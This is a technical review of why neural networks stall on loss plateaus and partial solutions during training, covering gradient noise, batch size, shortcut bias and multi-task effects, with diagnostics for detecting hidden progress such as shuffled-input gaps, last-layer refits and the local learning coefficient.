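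A network can leave a plateau without any gradient noise. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a model with four parameters, trained by plain gradient descent on a fixed set of 100 examples, slowed down near a degenerate region of the loss surface and later moved on. True traps also exist, as Makkuva and colleagues proved for one-layer Transformers with weight tying, so whether a network can escape depends on its architecture.

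A run that is still on the plateau when training ends is poor evidence that it was trapped. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a small recurrent network to recall which value had followed a given key, from input that was 80 per cent irrelevant tokens. The original schedule lowered the step size towards zero over 2,000 steps, and 3 of 16 runs learned the task. When the schedule was stretched to 4,000 steps, 11 of 16 runs with the same seeds had learned it by step 2,000, so many of the original runs had failed because the step size was lowered too early.

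A researcher could settle the question for a particular network by taking a saved copy from the middle of the plateau and continuing training in small steps, using the gradient over the whole dataset. This would take little compute, since the main selector experiments have at most 36,000 short examples. If the network were at a local minimum, it would stay there. If it were on a slope, the size of the gradient would remain clearly above zero. If it were near a saddle point, a small push in the direction that lowers the loss would shorten the plateau.

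### Does gradient noise help or delay escape?

Noise helps a network escape a shallow local minimum. A little noise also helps at an exact saddle point, because it pushes the weights away from that point. But noise can hide the useful gradient when that gradient is weak, so the slow-attention and weak-signal explanations both suggest that noise delays learning.

Sahasrabudhe found that higher learning rates (step sizes) delayed learning. With $K=20$ and a batch size of 128, the waiting time rose from 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 steps at 0.002, a factor of 3.6. Multiplying the number of steps by their size gives a 24-fold difference. At 0.005 the network didn't learn the task at all. Without noise, larger steps should have shortened the wait because each one changes the weights more.

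The figure of 3.6 comes from single runs of one small model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. When Sahasrabudhe repeated a condition with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting times was 22 to 71 per cent of their mean. Three runs at a learning rate of 0.002 averaged 5,750 steps, which would reduce the factor to 2.7. Three runs at 0.003 averaged 30,300 steps, so the slowdown at high learning rates is hard to dismiss as chance. For $K=5$, though, the average didn't rise steadily between 0.005 and 0.01.

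Smaller batches also make the gradient noisier. Sahasrabudhe varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate, again with $K=20$:

| Batch size | Waiting time in steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the 1.8-fold difference in examples processed to noise, and most of the 23-fold difference in steps to how much data each step covers. That is reasonable if the network has to be trained on every example a certain number of times. But if it only has to follow the gradient, small batches should need the same number of steps as large ones, because they give the same gradient on average. The whole 23-fold difference would then be due to noise. The true effect of noise is probably somewhere in between. The rise at batch size 512 fits either explanation,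 because once little noise remains, a larger batch mostly uses more data.

Sahasrabudhe's explanation is an "entropic force", in which noise tends to push the network back towards regions where the gradient is small. The gradient is supposedly small on the plateau because the pulls towards the $K$ candidates cancel. But the same paper rejects gradient cancellation as a cause because the waiting time did not grow with the number of strings. The two statements are compatible if cancellation makes the gradient small without determining how long the plateau lasts.

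Even so, the number of strings is an odd test, because the cancellation happens among the candidates for a single string. Changing $K$ at a fixed dataset size is a more direct test, and it didn't affect the waiting time either, though Adam's rescaling could hide a difference. Cancellation therefore remains a guess about why noise causes delay. Sahasrabudhe proposes measuring whether the noise points mostly away from the escape direction, but did not do so.

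Aquino-Michaels separated step size from noise in 120 runs of the recurrent network. The analysis estimated how the chance of escape in a given stretch of training depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and on the noise level, taken as $\eta^2/B$ for batch size $B$:

$$\text{escape rate} \;\propto\; \eta^{3.0}\left(\frac{\eta^2}{B}\right)^{-1.65}.$$

Doubling the learning rate at constant noise makes escape about eight times as likely, while doubling the noise alone cuts the chance of escape by two thirds. In practice, doubling the learning rate also quadruples the noise, so the two effects nearly cancel. Doubling the batch size triples the escape rate. A sweep of learning rates alone can therefore mislead, because it also changes the noise, which has the opposite effect on escape.

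This is better evidence on noise than the selector task provides, although the network wasn't a Transformer and its plateau was at chance level rather than at a partial solution. Noise may also act differently in grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and succeeds on new data much later. Aquino-Michaels cites a 2026 theory by Ersoy and Wiesner in which noise drives the escape during grokking.

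Batch size isn't a clean way to vary gradient noise either. *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries* (2026) shows that in linear self-attention, changing the batch size changes the best solution and the limit of stable training, even when the gradient is correct on average. A cleaner experiment would fix the batch size and learning rate and add artificial noise to the gradient, first along the escape direction and then along the others.

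### Smaller batches and shortcut bias

Li, Gai and Zhang seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026), where they argue that small batches make a network less dependent on shortcuts. They treat training examples as players in a game. Each example pushes the network towards either the core feature, which is always right, or the shortcut. The example's payoff is how much its own loss falls.

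Two numbers from their payoff formula show how this works. Suppose the network has partly learned the shortcut (a training intensity of 0.4) and not yet the core feature, and let the interference between the two be 0.5. The payoffs are then:

| The example pushes towards | The update favours the core feature | The update favours the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

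If all examples push towards the core feature, the gain per example is 1.2, compared with 0.6 if all push towards the shortcut. But in an even mixture, the average gain is 0.3 for the core feature and 0.45 for the shortcut. The core feature gives the larger gain only when more than 57 per cent of the examples already push towards it.

In full-batch training, every update combines all the examples, and Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the network relies on the shortcut in the long run. With small random batches, a batch will occasionally contain only examples that push the network towards the core feature. The network does better on these examples than on the rest, and its use of the core feature can then spread.

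The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so it doesn't explain how the core feature arises. The experiments used coloured handwritten digits, with colour matching the label in 90 per cent of cases. A fully connected network reached 100 per cent training accuracy both with the full batch and with batches of 128. The gradients of individual examples separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after training with batches of 128. Accuracy on new images was 97.1 and 98.1 per cent respectively, but those images had the same link between colour and label, so this comparison is weak evidence about shortcuts. A direct measure of shortcut bias is more relevant, and it fell as the batches became smaller.

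The two studies measure different things. Sahasrabudhe measured how long a network takes to leave a partial solution with a high training loss, while Li and colleagues measured which feature a network relies on after its training loss has reached zero. Noise could make a network slower to leave the partial solution and still favour a better rule in the end. To test this, a researcher could add a colour-like clue to the selector task that is right 90 per cent of the time, then record how long the network takes to leave the partial solution and which rule it ends up using at each batch size.

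### Does the early solution help or hinder?

If an easy rule uses up the training signal, learning it first should delay learning the right one. The flat-surface calculation for the pointer example suggests that learning the easy rule first helps, because attention gets no gradient there until the output weight $v$ has grown, and averaging makes $v$ grow.

Splitting the loss into two parts makes this visible. Let $c$ measure the progress of attention, from 0 for uniform attention to 1 for full weight on the right block. With the remaining weight spread evenly, the loss is

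$$s^2\left(1-\frac1k\right)(1-vc)^2 \;+\; \frac{s^2}{k}(1-v)^2.$$

The second term is everything that averaging contributes. It pulls $v$ towards 1, and a larger $v$ gives attention a larger gradient.

Drawing the blocks as before and then subtracting their mean from each one removes this term. The average of the new blocks is always zero, so averaging does not lower the loss. Reading the pointer still lowers it by $s^2(1-1/k)$, the same amount as from the averaging plateau in the original task.

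If early solutions mainly hinder learning, a network should learn this version faster, but the flat-surface calculation predicts that it will learn more slowly. When the attention score is a product of two small weights, $v$ becomes a third small factor that has to grow along with them. If all three start at 0.001, the earlier formulas give an escape time about 145 times as long under plain gradient descent. Using Adam would shrink the difference, and so would starting the output weight at an ordinary size.

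Edelman and colleagues' unigram experiment supports the view that early solutions hinder later learning, but it also made order more useful, which could explain the result too. Subtracting the mean avoids that problem.

The selector experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether the early solution slows learning. In the reverse task, the network gets an answer and must name the string it belongs to. Each answer belongs to only one string, so the loss has no plateau at $\log K$ from guessing among equally likely candidates. Yet for $K=20$ the network took 9,500 steps to learn the reverse task, compared with 3,200 for the original. Removing the early solution didn't speed up learning here, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The reverse task has longer outputs and requires the network to memorise each pair separately.

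Another version had two selectors, which together picked one of 20 answers. Using only one would have left four or five candidates, but the network went straight from the 20-candidate plateau to almost zero loss. Gradient descent evidently doesn't stop at every partial solution a task offers.

What a network learns during a plateau can be useful later. Aquino-Michaels found that a simple linear readout could recover 52 per cent of the key–value pairs from the memory of recurrent networks whose accuracy was still about 3 to 14 per cent. The networks had stored much of the information but hadn't learned to retrieve it.

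Sahasrabudhe also found progress before the drop. Shuffling the selectors between examples began to raise the loss about halfway through the waiting time, so the network was already using them. For $K=20$, this began at about step 2,750, and Sahasrabudhe puts the drop in the loss at about step 8,700. But the dataset-size experiment puts the drop for $K=20$ at 3,950 steps, and the batch-size experiment puts it at 3,200. The figure of 8,700 is suspiciously close to the 8,750 steps listed for $K=36$. Depending on which number is right, the selector had an effect for the last 68, 30 or 14 per cent of the wait. In all three cases the network uses the selector before the loss drops, but how long before is uncertain.

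### What sets the length of the plateau?

Under the flat-surface explanation, the length of the plateau should depend on how many small weights must grow together and how large their gradients are. If attention is the bottleneck, the number of irrelevant positions should matter most. Under the weak-signal explanation, the length should depend on how much credit the network gets for partial progress.

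In the selector task, the waiting time depended on the size of the dataset but not on the number of candidates, $K$. It was about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples and about 3,950 steps with 20,000, whether each string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 candidates. As the dataset size $D$ increased from 3,000 to 36,000 examples, the waiting time rose from 450 to 8,750 steps, in proportion to $D^{1.19}$.

Most of this growth is the time it takes to go through more data. At 128 examples per step, the network had trained on each example about 19 times before the drop with the smallest dataset and 31 times with the largest. If the number of repeats were constant, the exponent would be 1. Sahasrabudhe leaves the rest of the growth unexplained, and the exponent is uncertain because another set of Transformer runs gave 1.70.

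However, the network learned most of the strings together rather than one by one. Halfway through the waiting time, its accuracy wasn't above 80 per cent on any of 200 sampled strings. At one and a half times the waiting time, it was above 80 per cent on 99 per cent of them for $K=10$ and 87 per cent for $K=20$. This suggests a shared mechanism for using the selector, which makes the dependence on dataset size more puzzling.

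The standard selector task has 11 input tokens, and the versions with shorter or longer selectors differ by at most two tokens, which is too little to test whether much longer inputs cause longer plateaus. Longer inputs did cause longer plateaus in the cellular automata of Baherwani and colleagues, where the number of lookup tables hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because the automata network could work out each table from earlier rows, while the selector network had to memorise its answers.

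The structure of the data matters even when there is no attention pattern to find. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), Transformers learned to predict the second token of a random language from the first. The time to learn half of what was learnable grew in proportion to the vocabulary size $V$ for dense grammars and to $\sqrt V$ for sparse ones. A plain table of scores trained with Adam had the same exponents. For another simple model, *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) derives an escape time that depends mainly on the complexity of the target and only weakly on the width of the network.

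Researchers could use the selector task to test these factors together. They could add irrelevant tokens to the input at a fixed dataset size, vary the dataset size at a fixed input length, and repeat both experiments with a bonus on the attention to the selector. If the bonus removed the effects of both the extra tokens and the dataset size, attention would be the bottleneck in both cases. Each condition would need at least ten seeds because the waiting times vary so much.

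### Training on several tasks at once

Adding more tasks can shorten a plateau, even though the network then has more to learn. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer Transformers on sequences of input-output pairs from a hidden function. The network had to infer the function from the earlier pairs and apply it to the next input. The researchers trained on every combination of six kinds of function. The table gives the average number of steps before the network left the plateau on each kind.

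| Kinds of function trained together | Parity of two hidden inputs | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 13,100 |
| 2 | 16,100 | 6,100 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

The batch size was the same in every case, so when the network trained on six kinds of function, each kind supplied only a sixth of the examples. The network left the linear plateau after about 20,000 linear sequences, compared with 576,000 when it trained on linear sequences alone.

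The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison. Learning sparse linear functions alone took 16,500 steps in this experiment but only 2,300 in another from the same study. The parity result is more convincing, because the network never learned that task alone within a million steps. The effect also appeared with words. Learning from examples which of four words to select took more than 180,000 steps alone and 3,200 when the training data also included a two-word version.

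On the plateau, the network produced the best answer possible without using the examples to identify the function. When there were several kinds of function, it used the examples only to determine which kind applied. This partial solution does not involve averaging.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share a component that is hard to learn, and that seeing this component in several settings makes it easier to learn. As evidence, a network that had just left the plateau on one task usually left it sooner on the next. The shared component isn't simply an induction head, since training on a lookup task that requires one didn't help much. In one exception to the general pattern, a task based on random automata shortened the plateau for quadratic functions, but its own plateau didn't get shorter.

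The weak-signal explanation accounts for this most naturally, because each task adds gradient for the shared component. But an easy task could also move the weights off a flat region, or teach the network an attention pattern that the other tasks need. To tell these apart, a researcher could train a network on one task, transfer only its attention matrices and embeddings to a fresh network, and compare the result with transferring only the other layers.

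### Interventions compared

Few interventions favour just one explanation. The table sets the main ones against all three.

| Intervention and result | Flat loss surface | Slow attention | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with trained query and key matrices and embeddings: no plateau (Gopalani and Hu) | Fits | Predicted | Fits if attention lacks the signal |
| Start with a trained feed-forward network: plateau remains (Gopalani and Hu) | Fits | Predicted | Fits if attention lacks the signal |
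| Add a bonus to the right attention scores: plateau of about 100 steps at any row width (Baherwani and colleagues) | Fits | Predicted | No clear prediction |
| Add a loss on the running sums: the network learns multiplication (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*) | No clear prediction | Fits, since the loss also guides two heads | Predicted |
| Make counting useless: faster learning (Edelman and colleagues) | Against the pointer calculation, but order also gained value | No clear prediction | Predicted, with the same reservation |
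| Remove weight tying: a local minimum becomes a saddle point (Makkuva and colleagues) | Predicted | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Raise the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002: wait 3.6 times as long (Sahasrabudhe) | Against a local minimum, and not predicted by noise-free saddle theory | Fits if noise hides the attention gradient | Fits if noise hides the signal |
| Train on six kinds of function instead of one: linear plateau falls from 9,000 to 1,900 steps (Kim and colleagues) | Fits if one task moves the weights off the flat region | Fits if the tasks share a pattern other than an induction head | Predicted if the tasks share a component |

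## How to detect that training has stalled on a shortcut

A flat loss curve can mean that a network has learned all it can, has stalled on a partial solution, or will find the right rule a thousand steps later. Four tests help distinguish these cases: comparing the loss with that of simple rules, shuffling part of the input, examining the network's internal vectors, and using test data on which a shortcut and the right rule give different answers. These tests work best when the researcher knows the right rule, so Sahasrabudhe's selector task is a good example.

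### Comparing the loss with simple rules

The first step is to calculate the loss of several incomplete rules: always giving the same answer, answering with the mean of the inputs, predicting from token frequencies, and making the best possible prediction without one of the inputs. For a synthetic task, this takes only arithmetic. For other data, a researcher can train a second network without that input. The second network may stall too, so its loss is only an upper limit on the lowest loss possible without the input.

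The table gives these losses for the selector task with 1,000 strings and 20 possible answers per string, assuming that the four-character answers use the same 36 symbols as the strings and that all strings share the same 20 selectors.

| Rule | Loss per answer in nats |
|---|---|
| Guess each of the four characters separately | $4\ln 36 = 14.33$ |
| Guess among all 20,000 answers | $\ln 20{,}000 = 9.90$ |
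| Use the selector and ignore the string | $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.91$ |
| Use the string and ignore the selector | $\ln 20 = 3.00$ |
| Use both | 0 |

A plateau at 3.00 nats therefore suggests that the network uses the string but not the selector, since the other values are far from 3.00. If the training software averages the loss over tokens, it will report 3.00 nats for a four-character answer as 0.75, which makes the match easy to miss.

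Copying also belongs on the list of rules. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in blanked-out tokens, to complete matrices with missing entries. During its plateau, the network copied the masked input.

A network can have the same loss as a rule without following that rule. On the Markov chain where both symbols repeat with probability 0.9, counting symbols gives the same loss as guessing. In a more extreme case, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) proved in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a very wide network with one hidden layer and specially constructed starting weights can classify every training example correctly while its loss stays within 0.0201 nats of the loss from uniform guessing. With 101 classes, the network only has to give the right answer a probability of 1.01 per cent and each of the others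 0.99 per cent. Comparing the network's predictions with the rule's, as Edelman and colleagues did, is therefore a useful additional check. On the selector plateau, the network should give each of the 20 candidates a probability of about 5 per cent and other answers almost nothing.

A run that has reached the lowest possible loss can also look stalled. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this false alarm in reinforcement learning, where a language model answers questions and training rewards the good answers. A flat accuracy curve can mean that the model already succeeds about as often as it can. In the logs of such a saturated run, the scores still vary, but their average is close to a ceiling. If the run has instead lost its training signal, all the answers to a question start getting the same score early in training, so training can't favor one over another.

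### A numerical criterion for a plateau

Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026), in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, give a criterion that a program can apply. They studied a training method that sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random matrices instead of computing the exact gradient. Their networks often stalled near the loss of a constant predictor, which outputs the class frequencies for every input. They count a stretch of training as a plateau if it meets two conditions:

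- The loss, smoothed over five measurements, stays within 3 per cent of the constant predictor's loss for at least 50 steps.
- Accuracy is at most 5 percentage points above the share of the most common class.

The plateau ends when the measured loss first falls below 90 per cent of the constant predictor's loss. In the main experiment, a network classified handwritten digits with ten separate yes-or-no outputs. A constant predictor has a loss of about 3.25 nats on this task, so the plateau lies between 3.15 and 3.35 nats and ends when the loss falls below 2.93.

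When the model has learned a partial solution, a researcher can replace the constant predictor with the simple rule that matches the plateau. In the selector task with 20 candidates, the band then runs from 2.91 to 3.09 nats, and the plateau ends when the loss falls below 2.70 nats.

The thresholds need adjusting to the task. One of Sahasrabudhe's plateaus, with ten candidates, was 3.7 per cent above the calculated loss, so a 3 per cent band would miss it. For the pointer example with 64 blocks, the same band is too wide to distinguish averaging from always answering 0. The minimum of 50 steps also depends on the step size. Reddy and colleagues found that the time to leave the plateau was inversely proportional to the step size, so halving the step size should double the minimum.

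### Shuffling one input

The second test measures whether the network uses a particular input. The researcher evaluates the same batch twice, once normally and once after shuffling that input between the examples. Shuffling preserves how often each value occurs but breaks its link with the right answer. For the selector $z$, the measure is

$$\Delta_z = L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{normal}}.$$

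Sahasrabudhe dates the network's use of the selector from the first of three consecutive measurements with a gap above 0.1 nats.

Different shuffles can also distinguish one simple rule from another. The table gives the losses for the pointer example with four blocks, in units of $s^2$.

| Rule | Normal input | Pointers shuffled between examples | Blocks reordered within each example | Blocks taken from another example |
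|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average the blocks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Read the pointer | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Shuffling the pointers or reordering the blocks does not change the output of a network that averages its input or one that ignores it. Replacing the blocks with those from another example distinguishes the two, because it changes the output only if the network averages. The mean-field experiment by Adler and colleagues could not distinguish them for language models.

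One way to test whether a language model uses word order is to set its position vectors to zero during evaluation. Reordering the words instead produces nonsense, and the model may do badly on it for reasons unrelated to the rule it uses. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the position-vector test to a small language model and found that it began to affect the model's performance only after about 900 training steps. The test can underestimate how much a model uses order, because the causal mask still carries some position information.

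The gap between the shuffled and normal losses can't lag behind the fall in the normal loss. With shuffled selectors, the network has no information about which of the 20 candidates is right, so its average loss can't be lower than 3.00 nats. The gap is therefore at least as large as the amount by which the normal loss has fallen below 3.00. When the normal loss reaches 2.90, the gap is at least 0.1 nats, but a fall of that size is hard to see on a plot of the whole run. Sahasrabudhe's waiting time ends only when the loss falls below 1.50. The shuffle signal may therefore appear long before the loss drop partly because its threshold is more sensitive.

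A gap of zero is harder to interpret. Sahasrabudhe also trained a two-layer linear network, which stayed at $\log K$ for 30,000 steps with no gap. That network can't combine the string and the selector as the task requires, so more training would not have helped. But the Transformers that later solved the task also had no gap at the start of their plateaus.

The test has other limitations. If two inputs carry the same information, shuffling one of them may have no effect even though the network uses both. If the inputs depend on each other, shuffling creates combinations that never occur in training, and the loss may rise only because those combinations are unfamiliar. An input that the network doesn't use can still be present in its internal vectors, as the digits were in the picture task of Hoffmann and colleagues. Each shuffle requires one extra evaluation of the batch, which is practical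 even for a large model, but someone has to decide which tokens to shuffle.

### Attention, hidden states and probes

Looking inside the network can reveal changes that don't yet affect its answers. When the right attention pattern is known, the attention progress measure of Gopalani and Hu checks for it directly. Otherwise, a researcher can set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measure the change in loss. In the selector task with 20 candidates, this raised the loss by at most 0.022 nats before the drop. In the middle of the drop, removing one first-layer head raised it by 1.72 nats. The method located an important head but gave little advance warning. Part of the increase may also come from the zero output itself, which later layers never receive in normal use.

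Researchers can measure the similarity between hidden states without knowing the task. Gopalani and Hu compared hidden states at different positions in the same sequence, while Reddy and colleagues compared the vectors that a network produces for different inputs. In both cases, the vectors became nearly parallel during the plateau.

Nearly parallel vectors can still contain the information needed for the task. Reddy and colleagues fitted a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the hidden vectors. It classified 88.6 per cent of held-out digits correctly when few hidden units still responded to changes in the input. The same kind of probe reached 89.3 per cent on the untrained network. A linear classifier can do well on random features, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy for random weights.

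A network may also be slow to use information that a probe can find. Reddy and colleagues continued training only the output layer by gradient descent. After 3,000 steps, it reached 20.0 per cent accuracy on the hidden vectors from the plateau and 63.4 per cent on those from the untrained network. The hidden values varied 5.9 times less on the plateau, which weakens both the gradient and the effect of each weight change, so learning is about $5.9^2 \approx 35$ times slower. Centring and rescaling the vectors raised accuracy to 80.1 per cent.

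High similarity doesn't predict a long delay before the loss falls either. The full network took 117 steps with Adam to bring its loss clearly below the constant predictor's, compared with 537 with plain gradient descent, even though Adam left even fewer of its hidden units sensitive to the input.

### Hidden progress in parity learning

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) makes the classic case that a network can improve steadily while its loss stays flat. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them, which the network has to identify. As in the parity task of Abbe and colleagues, a network that misses even one of the relevant bits can do no better than chance.

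Many kinds of network stayed at chance for a long time and then solved the task abruptly. Two results suggest that training was not a random search for the right bits, which for $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ would mean searching 19,600 possible choices. In a random search, about 9.5 per cent of runs would succeed within the first tenth of the average time, but Barak and colleagues found no such early successes in a million short trials. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times when they received different random data.

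To make the progress visible, they measured how far any weight had moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

This grew gradually during the plateau, and its course was clearly different when they trained on random labels.

An idealised network from the same paper shows why accuracy rises so late. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own group of bits with one relevant bit per group. All weights start at 1, and on average only the relevant ones receive a gradient. With $k = 3$, each relevant weight follows $dw/dt = w^2$, so $w = 1/(1-t)$. At $t = 0.9$, it is ten times as large as the others. With 1,000 bits per group, the network's accuracy is then still only 50.8 per cent, although about nine tenths of the training time has passed. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that, for $k \geq 3$ and long inputs, this network's error stays above 49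 per cent for almost all of its training time.

Weight movement is a poor general-purpose detector, because weights can move without bringing the network closer to the right rule. The method's comparison with random labels is more useful. In the selector task, the equivalent control would be a network trained with permanently shuffled selectors. If a measure rises just as much in the control run, the rise isn't evidence of progress.

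### Refitting the last layer

A refit tests more directly whether the hidden layers have improved. The researcher freezes them, fits a new last layer to the training data, and measures its error on held-out data. If the rows of $H$ are the hidden vectors of the training examples and the rows of $T$ are the targets, ridge regression chooses

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \; \|HB - T\|^2 + \tau\|B\|^2,$$

where $\tau$ penalises large weights. The new layer never goes back into the network, so training continues as before.

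In September 2026, this method produced some of the clearest evidence of learning on a plateau. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studied two-layer networks with random inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions in the input space, which together form a subspace. To see which directions a network $f$ responds to, Kumar computed

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\right].$$

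The leading eigenvectors of $G$ are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. Kumar's alignment score is 1 if these eigenvectors span the right subspace and 0 if they are all orthogonal to one of its directions.

In one experiment, the target was a product of two functions, each depending on one input number. Over 50 runs, average alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 steps, and the average error of a refitted last layer fell from 0.829 to 0.455. But the network's own loss remained near 1, the loss from always outputting 0. Kumar counted a run as on the plateau while its loss stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 and its highest loss was at most 5 per cent above its lowest.

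The loss can stay flat because the weights are small. If a network's output has the right shape but every weight in its two layers is a tenth of its proper size, the output is a hundredth of its proper size. The loss is then $(1 - 0.01)^2 = 0.98$, though refitting the output's scale would bring it to 0.

Kumar also proved that alignment can rise by at least 0.5 and the refit error can fall by more than 0.399 during a plateau, after which the same network lowers its own loss. The proof covers a narrower class of targets that doesn't include this product, and it doesn't cover attention. It assumes exact averages over all possible inputs and very small starting weights, and it gives no practical limits on network size. Computing the alignment score also requires knowing the right subspace, whereas a refit needs only labelled data.

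Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested how early a refit can signal success. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, using 80 per cent of all pairs. In 20 runs with one hidden layer, they examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they chose before the runs began. Throughout this window, the networks answered every training pair correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent. The refit reached 90 per cent at step 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did.

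The order was reversed in all 30 Transformer runs, where the refit reached 50 per cent accuracy after the network did, typically 500 to 1,200 steps later. A poor refit therefore doesn't show that a network is stuck.

These plateaus also differ from a stall on an averaging solution because the networks had already fitted their training data. The optimiser contributed to the plateaus too, since it took steps of fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep changing even where the loss was flat. When the researchers replaced the update for the hidden layers of deeper networks with a more ordinary normalised gradient, the networks still learned the rule, but the loss kept falling while they learned it.

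### The local learning coefficient

Most of these measures require some idea of what the network should learn. The local learning coefficient doesn't, because it depends only on the shape of the loss surface. Take a local minimum $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards 0, this volume shrinks roughly as

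$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For two weights $x$ and $y$, the loss $x^2 + y^2$ has $\lambda = 1$. The flatter surface $x^2 + y^4$ has $\lambda = 3/4$, and if $y$ doesn't affect the loss at all, $\lambda = 1/2$. The coefficient is therefore lower when the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by taking many small random steps around the current weights, with a pull towards lower loss and another back to the starting point. The estimate is

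$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss, and the expectation is over the weights it visits.

Researchers tracked the coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, then checked what the model had learned in each stage.

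| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens often follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences and the use of positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No clear change found |

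A second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear function from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only 0.12 while the coefficient fell by 56. Over the same period, its predictions improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A change in the coefficient during a plateau therefore shows that the network is changing, but not that it is approaching the right rule.

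Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, and many plateaus lie near saddle points. Around a saddle, the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss than the current ones, which lowers the estimate and could make it negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to its starting point, but the result then depends on how close it is kept. The amount of computation is another obstacle for large models. Running the sampler for 1,000 steps at each of 100 saved copies would take 100,000 gradient computations, twice as many as the 50,000 steps used to train the language model.

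### Test data on which the rules disagree

The fourth test uses inputs for which the suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. It is most useful when the training loss is already low, because there is then no plateau to examine with the first test.

A shortcut can be detected with inputs on which it gives a different answer from the intended solution. In the pointer example, the right block could contain 1 and the other three $-1$, so that averaging gives $-0.5$ and reading the pointer gives 1. For a Markov chain with three symbols, a suitable sequence is AAACBAAACBAAAC. A network that only counts symbols gives A the highest probability of coming next, while one that uses their order favours B, which followed C both times. In the selector task, changing the selector while keeping the same string is enough, because a network that ignores the selector gives the same answer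 both times.

A wrong answer on such an input doesn't prove that the network uses the suspected shortcut, because the input may just be unfamiliar, as the large inputs were for the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues. Selecting cases from ordinary held-out data where the shortcut and the right rule disagree reduces this problem. The selector task avoids it, because every valid combination of string and selector occurs in training. A right answer excludes only the shortcuts that fail on that input. For most ordinary text, nobody can write down the right rule, so with large language models this test is limited to narrow abilities such as copying a repeated string.

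### Whether waiting will help

None of these measurements predicts how long a plateau will last, but some indicate that it may be ending. In the selector task with 20 candidates, guessing gives 5 per cent accuracy. Sahasrabudhe's network had 8.3 per cent at step 1,900 and 19.2 per cent at step 2,900, but its loss didn't fall below half the plateau value until step 3,950. Steady growth in accuracy or the shuffle gap is a good reason to keep training, especially if a control run doesn't show it.

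The decision is harder when nothing is changing. Sahasrabudhe trained one network on a version of the task with two selectors, 200 candidates per string and 200,000 examples. Its loss stayed at $\log 200$, or 5.3 nats, for 100,000 steps. It is unclear whether the network should have improved by then. Extrapolating from 36,000 examples, the $D^{1.19}$ trend in dataset size predicts a wait of about 67,000 steps, but the exponent of 1.70 from the other Transformer runs predicts about 160,000.

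The step size may also have been too large. The largest step size at which all of Sahasrabudhe's test runs succeeded fell from 0.01 with 5,000 examples to 0.001 with 36,000, and the limit for 200,000 may be lower still. The network might have needed more time, smaller steps, or a different architecture, and its loss curve would look the same in all three cases. A next test that would take little compute is to shuffle each selector separately at the last step. A clear gap for either selector would favour training for longer, while a gap of zero for both would leave all three possibilities open.
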